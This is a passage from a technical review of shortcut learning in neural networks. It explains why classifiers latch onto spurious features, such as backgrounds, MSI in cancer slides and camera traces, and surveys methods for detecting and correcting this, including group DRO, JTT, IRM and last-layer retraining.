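Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to prove that a two-layer network with linear units has no bias towards available features, while one with ReLU units does. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.) In the ReLU network, the feature with the larger value of aμ has more influence, where a is the feature's amplification and μ increases with its predictivity. So a feature that predicts the label correctly 85 per cent of the time outweighs one that does so 90 per cent of the time if its amplification is more than about 1.24 times as large. The proof establishes the direction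 of the bias but little about its size, and it assumes that examples of the same class vary very little.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dropped the assumption of small variation and found that linear networks can learn shortcuts too. Their training data form clusters, such as cows on grass, camels on sand and a few cows on sand. Larger clusters produce patterns with larger eigenvalues, so a network learns the majority's pattern first. That pattern also keeps more influence after training has finished. If the clusters' centres are at right angles to one another, the weight on cluster k's pattern has magnitude

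wₖ = πₖm / (v + πₖm²)

Here πₖ is the cluster's share of the data, m is its centre's distance from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. Suppose m is 1 and two clusters hold 45 and 5 per cent of the data. With v = 0.5, their weights are 0.47 and 0.09, so the larger cluster has about five times the weight. With v = 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.98, so the difference in size hardly matters. This explains why Hermann and colleagues found no bias in their linear case.

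Lim and colleagues also measured a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The kernel's large-eigenvalue patterns matched the shortcut labels better than the true ones. But they had identified the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the experiment did not test whether the kernel could reveal a shortcut in advance.

### Simplicity as compression

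The kernel and XOR results describe how training favours one feature over another. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) offers a way to calculate when the preferred feature will change. It treats learning as data compression. Suppose a sender has to transmit the labels of N photographs to someone who already has the photographs. The sender can describe a rule for predicting the labels, then supply whatever information the rule fails to predict. A simple rule has a short description but leaves more to supply.

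Information theory measures both costs in bits. If a rule gives the correct label a probability p, encoding that label takes −log₂ p bits: 1 bit when p is 0.5, and almost none when p is close to 1. The account predicts that a network will learn the rule with the lowest total

L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule (the model cost). D is the excess data cost per example, meaning the average number of bits beyond what the best possible predictor would need. The model cost is paid once, while the data cost grows with every example.

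Suppose that the cow and camel photographs come from several nature reserves and that three rules are available. The shortcut uses the ground and the intended rule uses the animal. A third rule memorises small details that identify each reserve, such as a fence or a camera's watermark, along with what the ground indicates there. It predicts the training labels best but fails in any new reserve. With invented costs, the totals in bits are:

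| Rule | Total cost | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 + 0.3N | 400 | 3,100 | 30,100 |
| Intended rule | 1,000 + 0.05N | 1,050 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Environment-memorising rule | 5,000 + 0N | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The shortcut needs the fewest total bits for small datasets. The intended rule takes 900 more bits to describe but saves 0.25 bits per example, so it needs fewer bits overall once the number of examples, N, passes 900/0.25 = 3,600. The memorising rule takes another 4,000 bits to describe and saves a further 0.05 bits per example, so it takes over at N = 4,000/0.05 = 80,000. The network should learn the intended rule between those sizes, so increasing N past 3,600 helps, but increasing it past 80,000 does harm.

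In an exact tie, as in the strict cow-and-camel data, both rules have the same data cost, so the one with the lower model cost is preferred at any N. A few exceptions can change which rule is preferred, but only with a lot of data. In the earlier example with one cow in a thousand on sand, relying on the ground adds only about 0.006 bits per picture to the data cost. With the same 900-bit difference in model cost, and an animal rule that is always right, the preference would switch to the animal rule at about 158,000 pictures.

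The formula can also explain Hermann and Lampinen's result. The XOR feature, which is right 90 per cent of the time, saves about 0.25 bits per example compared with the easy feature, which is right 80 per cent of the time. That comes to 65 bits over their 256 examples. The formula therefore predicts that the network will prefer the easy feature if XOR takes over 65 bits more to describe, but nobody has measured that difference.

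To test the account, Marty and colleagues altered Colored MNIST, a dataset of tinted handwritten digits. The task was to tell whether a digit was at least 5. In one version, the digit always predicted the label correctly, and its colour did so 75 per cent of the time. In another, the digit predicted the label correctly 85 per cent of the time and colour alone was useless, but each image also had a strip of pixels along one edge showing one of 100 patterns. A network that memorised which of two environments each pattern belonged to could combine this with the colour to get every label right.

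They estimated the model cost of each rule, because nobody knows the shortest description of a trained network. They trained networks on increasingly large samples in which only one feature was informative, and added up the excess loss on new examples until the network learned the rule. A rule is simple by this measure if the network can learn it from few examples. They then trained networks on the full data and shuffled one feature at a time to see which one affected accuracy most.

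The networks switched features much as predicted. In the first version, they relied on colour when data were scarce and on the digit when data were plentiful. In the second, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then fell as the networks learned the patterns. Marty and colleagues repeated the comparison while varying how reliable the features were and how many patterns there were. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, real networks switched gradually, using a mixture of features near the switching point.

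Estimates of learning speed, measured one feature at a time, can predict which feature a network will rely on when all are present. The estimates came from the same kind of network whose behaviour they were meant to predict, so they do not explain why colour is easier to learn than shape. The networks were small, with two hidden layers, and the features were designed to be separable. The account does not yet cover natural photographs, where many partly reliable features overlap.

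Pretraining could move both switching points. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network has already learned some of what the intended rule requires, so the rule takes fewer bits to encode. If it took 300 bits instead of 1,000 in the example above, the network would switch away from the shortcut at 800 examples instead of 3,600. But pretraining might also make individual reserves easier to recognise. If the memorising rule took 1,000 bits instead of 5,000, the intended rule would lose its advantage at 14,000 examples instead of 80,000.

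### Does the bias come from the architecture or from gradient descent?

Some of the bias is present before training starts. Hermann and Lampinen could use networks with random weights to predict which feature a trained network would prefer. *Neural Redshift* (2024) argues that each architecture favours functions of a particular level of complexity, even when its weights are random. It also describes an earlier proposal by Valle-Pérez, Mingard and their colleagues, supported by their preliminary experiments, that a function's chance of being learned is roughly proportional to its chance of appearing when the weights are drawn at random. If this holds generally, gradient descent mostly selects from functions that the architecture has already weighted towards simplicity.

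Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, separated the effects of training method and architecture by comparing networks trained with gradient descent against random networks that happened to fit the training data perfectly. With few training examples, wider networks generalised better only when trained with gradient descent, so the benefit came from the training method. Deeper networks generalised worse in both cases, which points to the architecture as the cause.

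The choice of optimiser also affects which rule a network prefers. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) studies networks with two linear layers, where theorists can follow the learning of each component of the data exactly. Ordinary gradient descent shows a form of simplicity bias: it learns the strongest component first, and the time to learn each one is inversely proportional to its strength. Spectral gradient descent, an idealised relative of the newer optimiser Muon, lacks this bias even with the same architecture and data. It learns all components at the same speed and finishes the weak ones first.

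### Is simplicity bias Occam's razor?

Large neural networks can fit their training data perfectly in countless ways, most of which would fail on new examples, yet they usually do well on held-out data. Several researchers have explained this with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On this view, training selects a simple function from all those that fit. The computer scientist Mikhail Belkin has called choosing the smoothest function that fits the data "a very pure form of Occam's razor".

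A very large network can still compute a simple function, so simplicity here has to describe the function, not the number of parameters. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one able to fit the data.

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) objects that no theorem connects the simplicity of a single rule to good generalisation. The existing theorems concern the set of rules a learner chooses from. Suppose that 20 examples have random yes/no labels. Any one rule has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20, so a set of 1,000 rules has at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a match. A perfect fit from such a small set is therefore good evidence that the rule captures a real pattern. The argument works equally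 well if each of the 1,000 rules is very complicated.

This reasoning does not apply to large networks, because they choose from an enormous set of functions. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image classifiers could fit randomly assigned labels almost perfectly. Supporters of the Occam explanation therefore rely on the simplicity of the one function that training returns. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it. For example, the background rule becomes the simpler one if we describe each animal by whether it is "at home". According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, calling the preferred functions "simple" makes an assumption about the world look like an established principle.

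Some theorems give useful guarantees for individual networks that compress well, but these guarantees are tight only for data that compressible networks can fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three possible reasons to expect data to be like this: the world may be simple, people may collect and organise data in ways that create simple patterns, or particular kinds of data may have a structure that suits particular networks. They do not endorse any of these reasons.

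The evidence so far best fits the third reason, because the value of simplicity varies between tasks. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Teney and colleagues, which found that standard ReLU networks are close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted the simplicity bias in CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Models with a stronger bias did better on out-of-distribution images, while those with a weaker bias better resisted adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to cause errors.

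The out-of-distribution result does not necessarily contradict the evidence that simplicity bias produces shortcuts, because Chang and colleagues defined simplicity as responding more to an image's coarse structure than to its fine detail. A model could ignore fine detail and still classify cows by the grass, since a green field is part of the coarse structure.

Even a proof that simple functions generalise well would not settle which rule a trainer should want, because it would concern held-out accuracy, and the animal rule and the background rule are equally accurate on held-out examples in the strict cow-and-camel data. Simplicity bias can explain why a network learns the background rule, but it gives no reason to think the trainers meant the simpler rule.

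## How can anyone tell which rule a model has learned?

A trained model gives an output for any input, including kinds missing from its training data. In the strict cow-and-camel example, sixteen rules fit the training photographs, and the model's labels for the four missing kinds of picture would show which rule it had learned. But that example has only three yes/no features, and with 30 there would be about a billion kinds of picture. Testers of a real model therefore have to choose which features to vary, and a model can pass every test while relying on a feature that none of the tests changed.

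### Comparing subgroups

Testers who suspect that a model relies on a particular feature can check with a stratified test. Recent cancer research shows how much the results can change their assessment of the model.

Doctors usually need genetic tests to find out which mutations a tumour carries. Researchers have trained networks to predict the mutations from microscope slides, which are much cheaper. One target is a mutation in the gene BRAF. In bowel cancer, it often occurs alongside microsatellite instability (MSI), a condition in which faulty DNA repair lets errors build up. MSI changes how a tumour looks, for example by drawing in many immune cells. A network can therefore get many BRAF labels right by recognising MSI.

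Dawood, Minhas and colleagues tested for such shortcuts in 2026, using more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, bowel, lung and womb cancers. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, accuracy fell substantially when they tested models within a single subgroup, such as tumours with MSI. Every tumour in that group has MSI, so recognising MSI no longer helps a model tell which ones have the BRAF mutation. They also found that on some tasks the models scored just over 80 per cent, while tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assign, scored about 75 per cent.

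An independent study shows how far MSI alone can take a model. Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues, in *Assessing genotype−phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning* (2025), trained a network on slides from 731 patients with bowel cancer and tested it on 645 others:

| | BRAF mutated | BRAF not mutated |
|---|---|---|
| MSI | 96 | 81 |
| No MSI | 39 | 429 |

The network's AUROC for BRAF was 0.78. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the mutation gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A rule based only on MSI, which gives a high score to every tumour with MSI and a low score to the rest, has the same AUROC. It gives high scores to 96 of the 135 patients with the mutation (71 per cent) and low scores to 429 of the 510 without it (84 per cent). For a yes/no rule, AUROC is the average of those two percentages.

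The match does not prove that the network used only MSI. The network had to infer MSI from the slides, and among patients without MSI its scores were slightly higher for those with the BRAF mutation. But an AUROC of 0.78 is no evidence that the network detected anything specific to BRAF. The MSI rule would miss 39 patients with the mutation and wrongly flag 81 without it.

Removing the MSI labels from training made little difference. In one group of test patients, the BRAF score fell only from 0.77 to 0.76, presumably because the visible signs of MSI were still in the slides. Gustav and colleagues call these signs "an integrated phenotype rather than a confounder", and that is reasonable for some purposes. A network that relies on MSI could help decide which patients should have a genetic test, but it would be a poor replacement for the test.

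A network can score lower within a subgroup even if it has learned real signs of BRAF. If it used both those signs and MSI, its score would drop among tumours with MSI, because MSI would no longer help distinguish them. If it used only MSI, its score would fall to 0.5. These two cases are hard to tell apart in small groups, and only 39 patients here had the mutation without MSI.

Subgroup tests also require someone to have recorded the suspected feature. In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described a network that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is visible on later X-rays. The network did much better on patients with drains than on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. The dataset didn't record drains, so the researchers had to label the drains themselves before they could see the difference.

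### Searching for subgroups nobody has named

Testers wouldn't have to guess the feature if ordinary accuracy predicted how a model would do elsewhere, and there was good evidence that it did. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the held-out and out-of-distribution accuracy of more than 3,000 models. On many pairs of datasets, the results fell almost exactly on a rising line after a standard rescaling of the percentages. For 219 ImageNet models tested on a newer set of pictures, collected the same way as the original, the line accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation. Some researchers took such results to mean that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

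Miller and colleagues had reported exceptions themselves. Models with 95 per cent held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent on tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data.

Even where the line holds, averaging can hide a group of inputs on which models with higher held-out accuracy do worse. Suppose model A labels 95 per cent of held-out cow and camel photographs correctly, and model B labels 85 per cent correctly. Both then label 1,000 photographs from a new country. On the 700 that look like the training pictures, they again score 95 and 85 per cent. The other 300 show cows on sand and camels on grass, and on these A scores 40 per cent and B scores 60. Overall, A still scores higher, with 78.5 per cent to B's 77.5, although it does much worse on those 300 pictures.

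Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to find such groups. It works in three steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and measure each one's held-out accuracy.
2. Record which pictures from the new setting each model gets right.
3. Search for a subset of those pictures, of a chosen size, on which the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the subset is as low as possible.

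The largest effect came from 1,800 models that classify chest X-rays by whether they show a medical finding. The models were trained on four collections of X-rays and tested on a fifth from another hospital system. Across all 71,433 new X-rays, the correlation between accuracy on the first four collections and accuracy on the fifth was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000, or 77 per cent, it was −0.60. The overall correlation can be positive despite such a large subset if the models' scores differ less on the subset than on the remaining images. In other datasets, the subsets with a clear negative correlation ranged from 6 per cent of a set of sketches to about half of a set of online comments.

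Accounts of this result often state it more strongly. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from the researchers' university, MIT, reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75 per cent of patients at another. A correlation of −0.60 describes a tendency across all 1,800 models. It does not show that the top model came last, or how far behind the better models fell.

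Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset using one group of models and measured the correlation on another, because anyone who searches 71,433 images for a subset with a negative correlation will probably find one. The correlation stayed negative in the second group, even when the two groups had different architectures. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so the method was not just collecting difficult or mislabelled images. These checks used new models but the same images, so they don't show whether the pattern would recur in new patients.

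OODSelect doesn't need a list of suspected features, but it needs labelled data from the new setting and a great deal of computation, and it doesn't identify the feature responsible. The X-ray subset differed from the full set in sex, race, some conditions of the lining of the lungs and the presence of support devices, and any of these differences might be only a by-product. For ordinary photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues had AI models write descriptions of the subsets, but the results were inconsistent. The cause may not be a shortcut, because noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also make the two accuracies move in opposite directions, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line*.

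The method can also miss shortcuts. It detects differences between models, so it would miss a background rule that they had all learned equally well. It would also miss a shortcut that worked as well at the second hospital as at the first.

### Probing a model's representations

The methods so far use only a model's outputs. Probing uses a simple classifier, called a probe, to examine the model's internal activity. For example, Hermann and Lampinen used a linear probe to read colour and shape from their networks. If a probe can predict a property from a network's representation (the list of numbers the network computes from each picture), the representation contains information about that property.

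Researchers have used probes to find traces of the camera in vision encoders, the networks that many other systems use to turn pictures into representations. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, showed that the similarity between two pictures' representations can depend on how the pictures were processed and which camera took them. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, traced this to the training data. Photographers use different equipment and settings for different subjects. In one large web collection, for example, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The settings leave faint patterns in the pixels, which a network can use as clues to the subject.

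To test this explanation, Stojnić and colleagues created the correlation themselves. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 combinations of JPEG compression settings and recompressed the training pictures. In different versions of the dataset, anywhere from none to all of the pictures got their class's settings, and the rest got random ones. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each version.

When the compression settings were not correlated with the classes, a probe could barely detect them, but it became more accurate as the correlation grew. The probe also got better at detecting resizing and the make of camera, which the researchers had not tied to the classes, so the network seemed to have become more sensitive to faint pixel patterns in general. With strong correlations, accuracy fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures processed under the same scheme as the training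 set, so ordinary held-out accuracy would have made the shortcut look like an improvement.

A probe can succeed even if the network does not use the information it detects. In the ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, compression and resizing became easier to detect with a probe over the first three of the network's five blocks of layers, then harder in the deeper ones. A probe of the third block would detect plenty of information that the network later largely discards.

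Stojnić and colleagues therefore also measured how much compression and resizing interfere with classification. They classified each test picture by finding the training pictures with the most similar representations. In one condition, the test picture had the same compression settings as pictures of the correct class, and in the other it had the same settings as pictures of the wrong classes. If compression had no influence, accuracy would be the same in both. In a network trained on computer-generated pictures, the gap was 2 percentage points for compression and about 6 for resizing. They describe this network as comparable to one trained on ordinary ImageNet.

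Probing and interference can lead to different conclusions. Stojnić and colleagues trained encoders on captioned web pictures in which camera settings were more or less strongly linked to the subject. Interference generally rose with the strength of the link, but the probe results were less clear. Interference is the better evidence here because it measures an effect on the network's classifications.

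A probe also needs labels for the property it tests, so researchers must think of the camera before they can test for it. If a linear probe fails, the network may still encode the information nonlinearly.

### Tracing a decision back to the input

An attribution map, usually a heatmap, scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output. Testers don't have to name a suspect feature beforehand, but they do have to recognise it in the map. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a classifier that identified horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues found this shortcut in 2019 with SpRAy, a tool that groups the maps of many images to reveal the different strategies a model uses. In Delzer and Bender's tests, SpRAy had trouble with complex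 features and with datasets in which very few images broke the spurious correlation.

Maps work best when the shortcut occupies its own part of the image, as the copyright tag did and as surgical ink beside a skin lesion does. Testers can confirm what a map suggests with a contrastive test. Winkler and colleagues ran such a test in 2019, comparing a network's cancer scores for pictures of the same harmless moles with and without ink. The ink raised the scores.

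Gustav and colleagues checked their bowel-cancer network for a similar problem, because pathologists had drawn on most of the slides with pens. They reviewed heatmaps for 25 patients and found that the network concentrated on the tumour and rarely on the pen marks. But the visible signs of MSI are also in the tumour, so the heatmaps could not show which property of the tissue the network had used. For one patient with MSI and no BRAF mutation, the network gave the slide a score of 0.99 for MSI and 0.95 for BRAF, and the two heatmaps highlighted similar areas.

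Some newer tools are designed to describe that property in words. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) tested one on networks that recognise applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. They introduced five spurious correlations, one at a time. To link applause with laughter, for instance, they trained one network on applause clips that all contained laughter, and another on clips without any.

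One tool silences short stretches of a recording to find those that most affect a network's output, and keeps the top tenth. Six audio-language models then describe what remains. A text model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips into a few recurring concepts, and the tool reports the concepts that at least three of the six audio models agree on.

Bolaños and colleagues first checked which shortcuts the networks had learned by testing each network on target clips with and without the planted sound. Each score below is the average of the share of target clips the network identified and the share of other clips it correctly rejected.

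| Target and planted sound | Score with planted sound | Score without it | Concepts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | laughter, applause |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | speaking, water splashing |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

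Four networks lost accuracy without the planted sound, and the tool clearly named that sound for three of them. For the fourth, it described the wind only as "continuous sound". One of the six audio models identified the wind, but its answer was discarded because three models had to agree. The dog network had not learned to rely on the clock, and the tool correctly reported no clock.

The evidence for the wind shortcut is weaker than it appears from the table. The clips with and without wind were different recordings, and a network trained without wind also scored higher on the windy ones (0.85 versus 0.76). About half of the drop from 0.89 to 0.71 may therefore have occurred because the clips without wind were harder. The liquid network's result doesn't have this problem, because its counterpart trained without speech scored 0.83 on both sets.

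Silencing a stretch of audio removes every sound in it, so the tool cannot separate laughter from applause when they overlap. Its descriptions can also be wrong, as when it described what was apparently a small dog's high-pitched bark as "sneezing". Someone still has to judge whether the network should use the sounds the tool lists. For the applause network trained without laughter, the tool listed "crowd noise", and 21 of the 30 clips behind that result had crowd-related labels. Whether the network should use crowd noise to recognise applause depends on where its trainers plan to use the network.

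## Can training be changed so that a model stops relying on a spurious feature?

Several training methods reduce a model's reliance on a spurious feature. All of them need some examples in which that feature and the intended one disagree, and nearly all need someone to name the spurious feature. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which rare exceptions barely affect. Suppose a model is right on 99 per cent of the examples that follow the spurious correlation and 40 per cent of those that break it. If 95 per cent of examples follow it, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 96 per cent. A model that was right on 95 per cent of both kinds would have slightly lower overall accuracy.

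Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy. They sort the examples into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and take the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst:

min over groups g of P(f(X) = Y | group g)

By this measure, the first model scores at most 40 per cent and the second 95.

The usual test is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds. The task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the background matches the bird in 95 per cent of the 4,795 training pictures:

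| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Land bird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Water bird | 56 | 1,057 |

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on these pictures in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy on test pictures was 97.3 per cent, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0 per cent.

### Minimising the largest group loss

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst. It looks for network weights θ that minimise

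max over groups g of L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss on group g. In practice, switching abruptly from one group to another makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues change the emphasis gradually:

1. Give every group an importance weight.
2. Draw an example from one of the groups and compute its loss.
3. Multiply that group's importance by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescale all the importances to add up to 1.
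4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the example, multiplied by its group's importance, and return to step 2.

Groups with high losses gain influence over the network until their losses fall.

Group DRO did not work well at first, because a large network can memorise 56 pictures. Once the network fits every training example, the loss is close to zero in every group, so group DRO has little left to improve. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature was gender, ordinary training and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1 per cent.

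Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorisation by making the usual penalty on large network weights thousands of times stronger. On Waterbirds, ordinary training then did even worse, at 21.3 per cent, because a network that can't fit everything gets the lowest average loss by misclassifying the rarest group. Group DRO's score rose to 84.6 per cent. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

Small groups still showed a larger gap between training and test accuracy, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 water birds on land as for the 3,498 land birds on land. With this adjustment and wider tuning, worst-group accuracy reached 91.4 per cent, compared with 63.7 per cent for ordinary training. Average accuracy fell from 97.0 to 93.5 per cent, so a trainer who compared the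 two models by average accuracy would have picked the one with the lower worst-group accuracy.

A simpler remedy, drawing training examples from every group equally often, reached 88.0 per cent on Waterbirds. But on MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, it scored 64.8 per cent, below ordinary training (66.4) and far below group DRO (77.7). Both remedies require a group label for every training example.

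### Finding the exceptions through a network's mistakes

Labelling the background of every picture is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoided it by using a network's mistakes to find the exceptions. Because networks tend to learn easy features first, a network that has trained only briefly will misclassify many of the pictures in which the background is misleading. Their method, known as JTT, has four steps:

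1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Add extra copies of those examples to the training set.
4. Train a second network on the enlarged set.

On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 87.5 per cent of the water birds on land. Such birds made up 19.1 per cent of its mistakes but only 1.2 per cent of the training set. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6 per cent with ordinary training to 86.7 per cent.

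About half of the mistakes, though, were water birds on water, where the background gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network got these wrong because water birds of any kind are fairly rare in the training set. When they did not copy those pictures, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7 per cent, so part of the gain came from training on more water birds in general. Replacing every misclassified picture with a random one from the same group made almost no difference (86.0 per cent), so the number of copied pictures from each group mattered much more than which pictures they were.

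JTT trains without group labels, but Liu and colleagues used them to choose when to stop the first network and how many copies to make. They compared worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, on a validation set (separate examples used for choosing settings). When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 62.5 per cent on Waterbirds and from 81.1 to 40.6 per cent on CelebA. A small number of labels was enough on Waterbirds, where JTT still scored 86.9 per cent with 119 labelled validation pictures, though it scored 76.0 with half as many.

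### Comparing environments

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses a different kind of label. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed it in the paper that contains the cow-and-camel thought experiment. It needs training data from several known environments, such as different nature reserves, and it favours rules that predict equally well in all of them. In the version given by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, training minimises

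Σₑ Rₑ(f) + λ Σₑ (dRₑ(αf)/dα at α = 1)²

Here f is the model's output score and Rₑ is its average loss in environment e. Multiplying the score by α makes the model more or less confident without changing its answers. The derivative is zero when no such change would reduce the loss, so the second sum penalises a model whose confidence is wrong for any of the environments. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty.

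Suppose the ground gives the right label for 95 per cent of pictures in one reserve and 85 per cent in another, while the animal's blurry outline gives it for 80 per cent in both. Ordinary training favours the ground, which is right 90 per cent of the time overall. But a model that is 90 per cent confident in the ground is underconfident in the first reserve and overconfident in the second, so it incurs a penalty that a model 80 per cent confident in the outline avoids. If we compare only these two rules, using the logistic loss, the outline has the lower total loss once the penalty's weight, λ, exceeds about 15.

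The method therefore depends on how much the shortcut's reliability varies. If the ground predicted the correct label 90.5 per cent of the time in one reserve and 89.5 per cent in the other, λ would have to be about 100 times larger. If it were equally reliable in both, no value of λ would be enough. Wang and colleagues also note that when a shortcut varies only weakly between environments, invariance methods can return a rule that still relies on it.

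Memorisation undermines IRM for the same reason it undermines group DRO. A network that fits every training example with high confidence has almost no loss in any environment, so the IRM penalty also disappears. IRM also cannot identify the environments itself. If the data from different reserves has already been mixed together, separating it again requires a further assumption, such as JTT's assumption that the examples a model gets wrong early in training are the exceptions.

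### Retraining only the last layer

The methods so far change how the whole network learns. Another approach needs less computation and is based on the idea that ordinary training may already have taught the network the intended feature. The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the earlier layers. If those numbers encode both the bird and the background, the network may rely on the background only because the last layer gives it too much weight.

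Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson developed deep feature reweighting (DFR) from this idea:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Take examples that the network has not seen, and discard some until all the groups are the same size.
4. Fit a new last layer to the remaining examples.

According to Delzer and Bender, retraining the last layer on a balanced set about a quarter the size of the training data matched the performance of methods such as group DRO in the original experiments. The new last layer can only use what the frozen layers already compute, so a gain from retraining is good evidence that the frozen layers had learned something about the intended feature.

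Wang and colleagues trained networks with two versions of a method, which differed in how they divided the data into environments. Worst-group accuracy was 69.0 per cent with one version and 78.9 per cent with the other. After they fitted new last layers to group-balanced data, the scores were 90.6 and 90.3 per cent. The earlier layers were therefore about equally useful, and the original gap of nearly ten points came from the last layers.

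It is less clear how much of the intended feature networks learn from the biased training data. The networks in the standard Waterbirds experiments were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes dozens of kinds of bird, so they may have already learned features that distinguish birds. Hermann and Lampinen found that ordinary training can also suppress a feature, and a new last layer can't recover information that earlier layers have discarded.

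Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), a method by Qiu and colleagues, retrains the last layer without group labels. It uses held-out examples with the same imbalance as the training set and gives more weight to those that the original network found difficult. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, give the weight of example i as

ωᵢ = β_yᵢ exp(−γp̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ β_yⱼ exp(−γp̂ⱼ)

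where p̂ᵢ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label. The factor β_yᵢ is one divided by the number of held-out examples with that label, which evens out the classes. The constant γ controls how strongly the weights favour difficult examples, and the sum in the denominator makes the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the network gives "cow" a probability of 0.98 for pictures of cows on grass and 0.10 for pictures of cows on sand. With γ = 3, each sand picture gets e^(3 × 0.88), or about 14, times the weight of a grass picture. If one cow picture in twenty is on sand, the sand pictures' share of the total weight on cows rises from 5 per cent to about 42 per cent. With γ = 0, AFR only balances the classes.

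### Why last-layer retraining works

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar reported in 2023 that retraining the last layer improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out examples were as imbalanced as the training set. They called this a "free lunch" because the new layer seemed to become less biased without information about which examples were exceptions. Two of them later investigated the cause with Hill.

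Hill and colleagues first suspected neural collapse, in which a network's internal representations of all the training examples in a class can shrink towards their average late in training. Since most water birds appear on water, that average would mostly reflect water birds on water, and a last layer trained on it would be biased. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, so retraining on them might lead gradient descent towards the boundary with the widest margin between classes, which under some conditions also gives the best worst-group accuracy.

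Hill and colleagues tested each part of this explanation on four datasets and rejected it. They measured collapse as the ratio of the spread of representations within classes to the spread between classes, which approaches zero as classes collapse. The ratio did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and it was similar for training and held-out examples. The retrained last layer was also still far from the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps.

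They then tested whether group balance could explain the gains. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and for the retraining, keeping the amount of data constant. The ordinary networks used for comparison also trained on the data held out for retraining the other networks, so extra data could not explain a difference. Retraining generally helped when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set and hurt when it was less balanced.

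Worst-group accuracy after retraining also closely followed the accuracy of networks trained from the start with the same group balance. The average correlation was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Correlations were less consistent on CelebA, where one of the five was only 0.35. Each result came from three random seeds.

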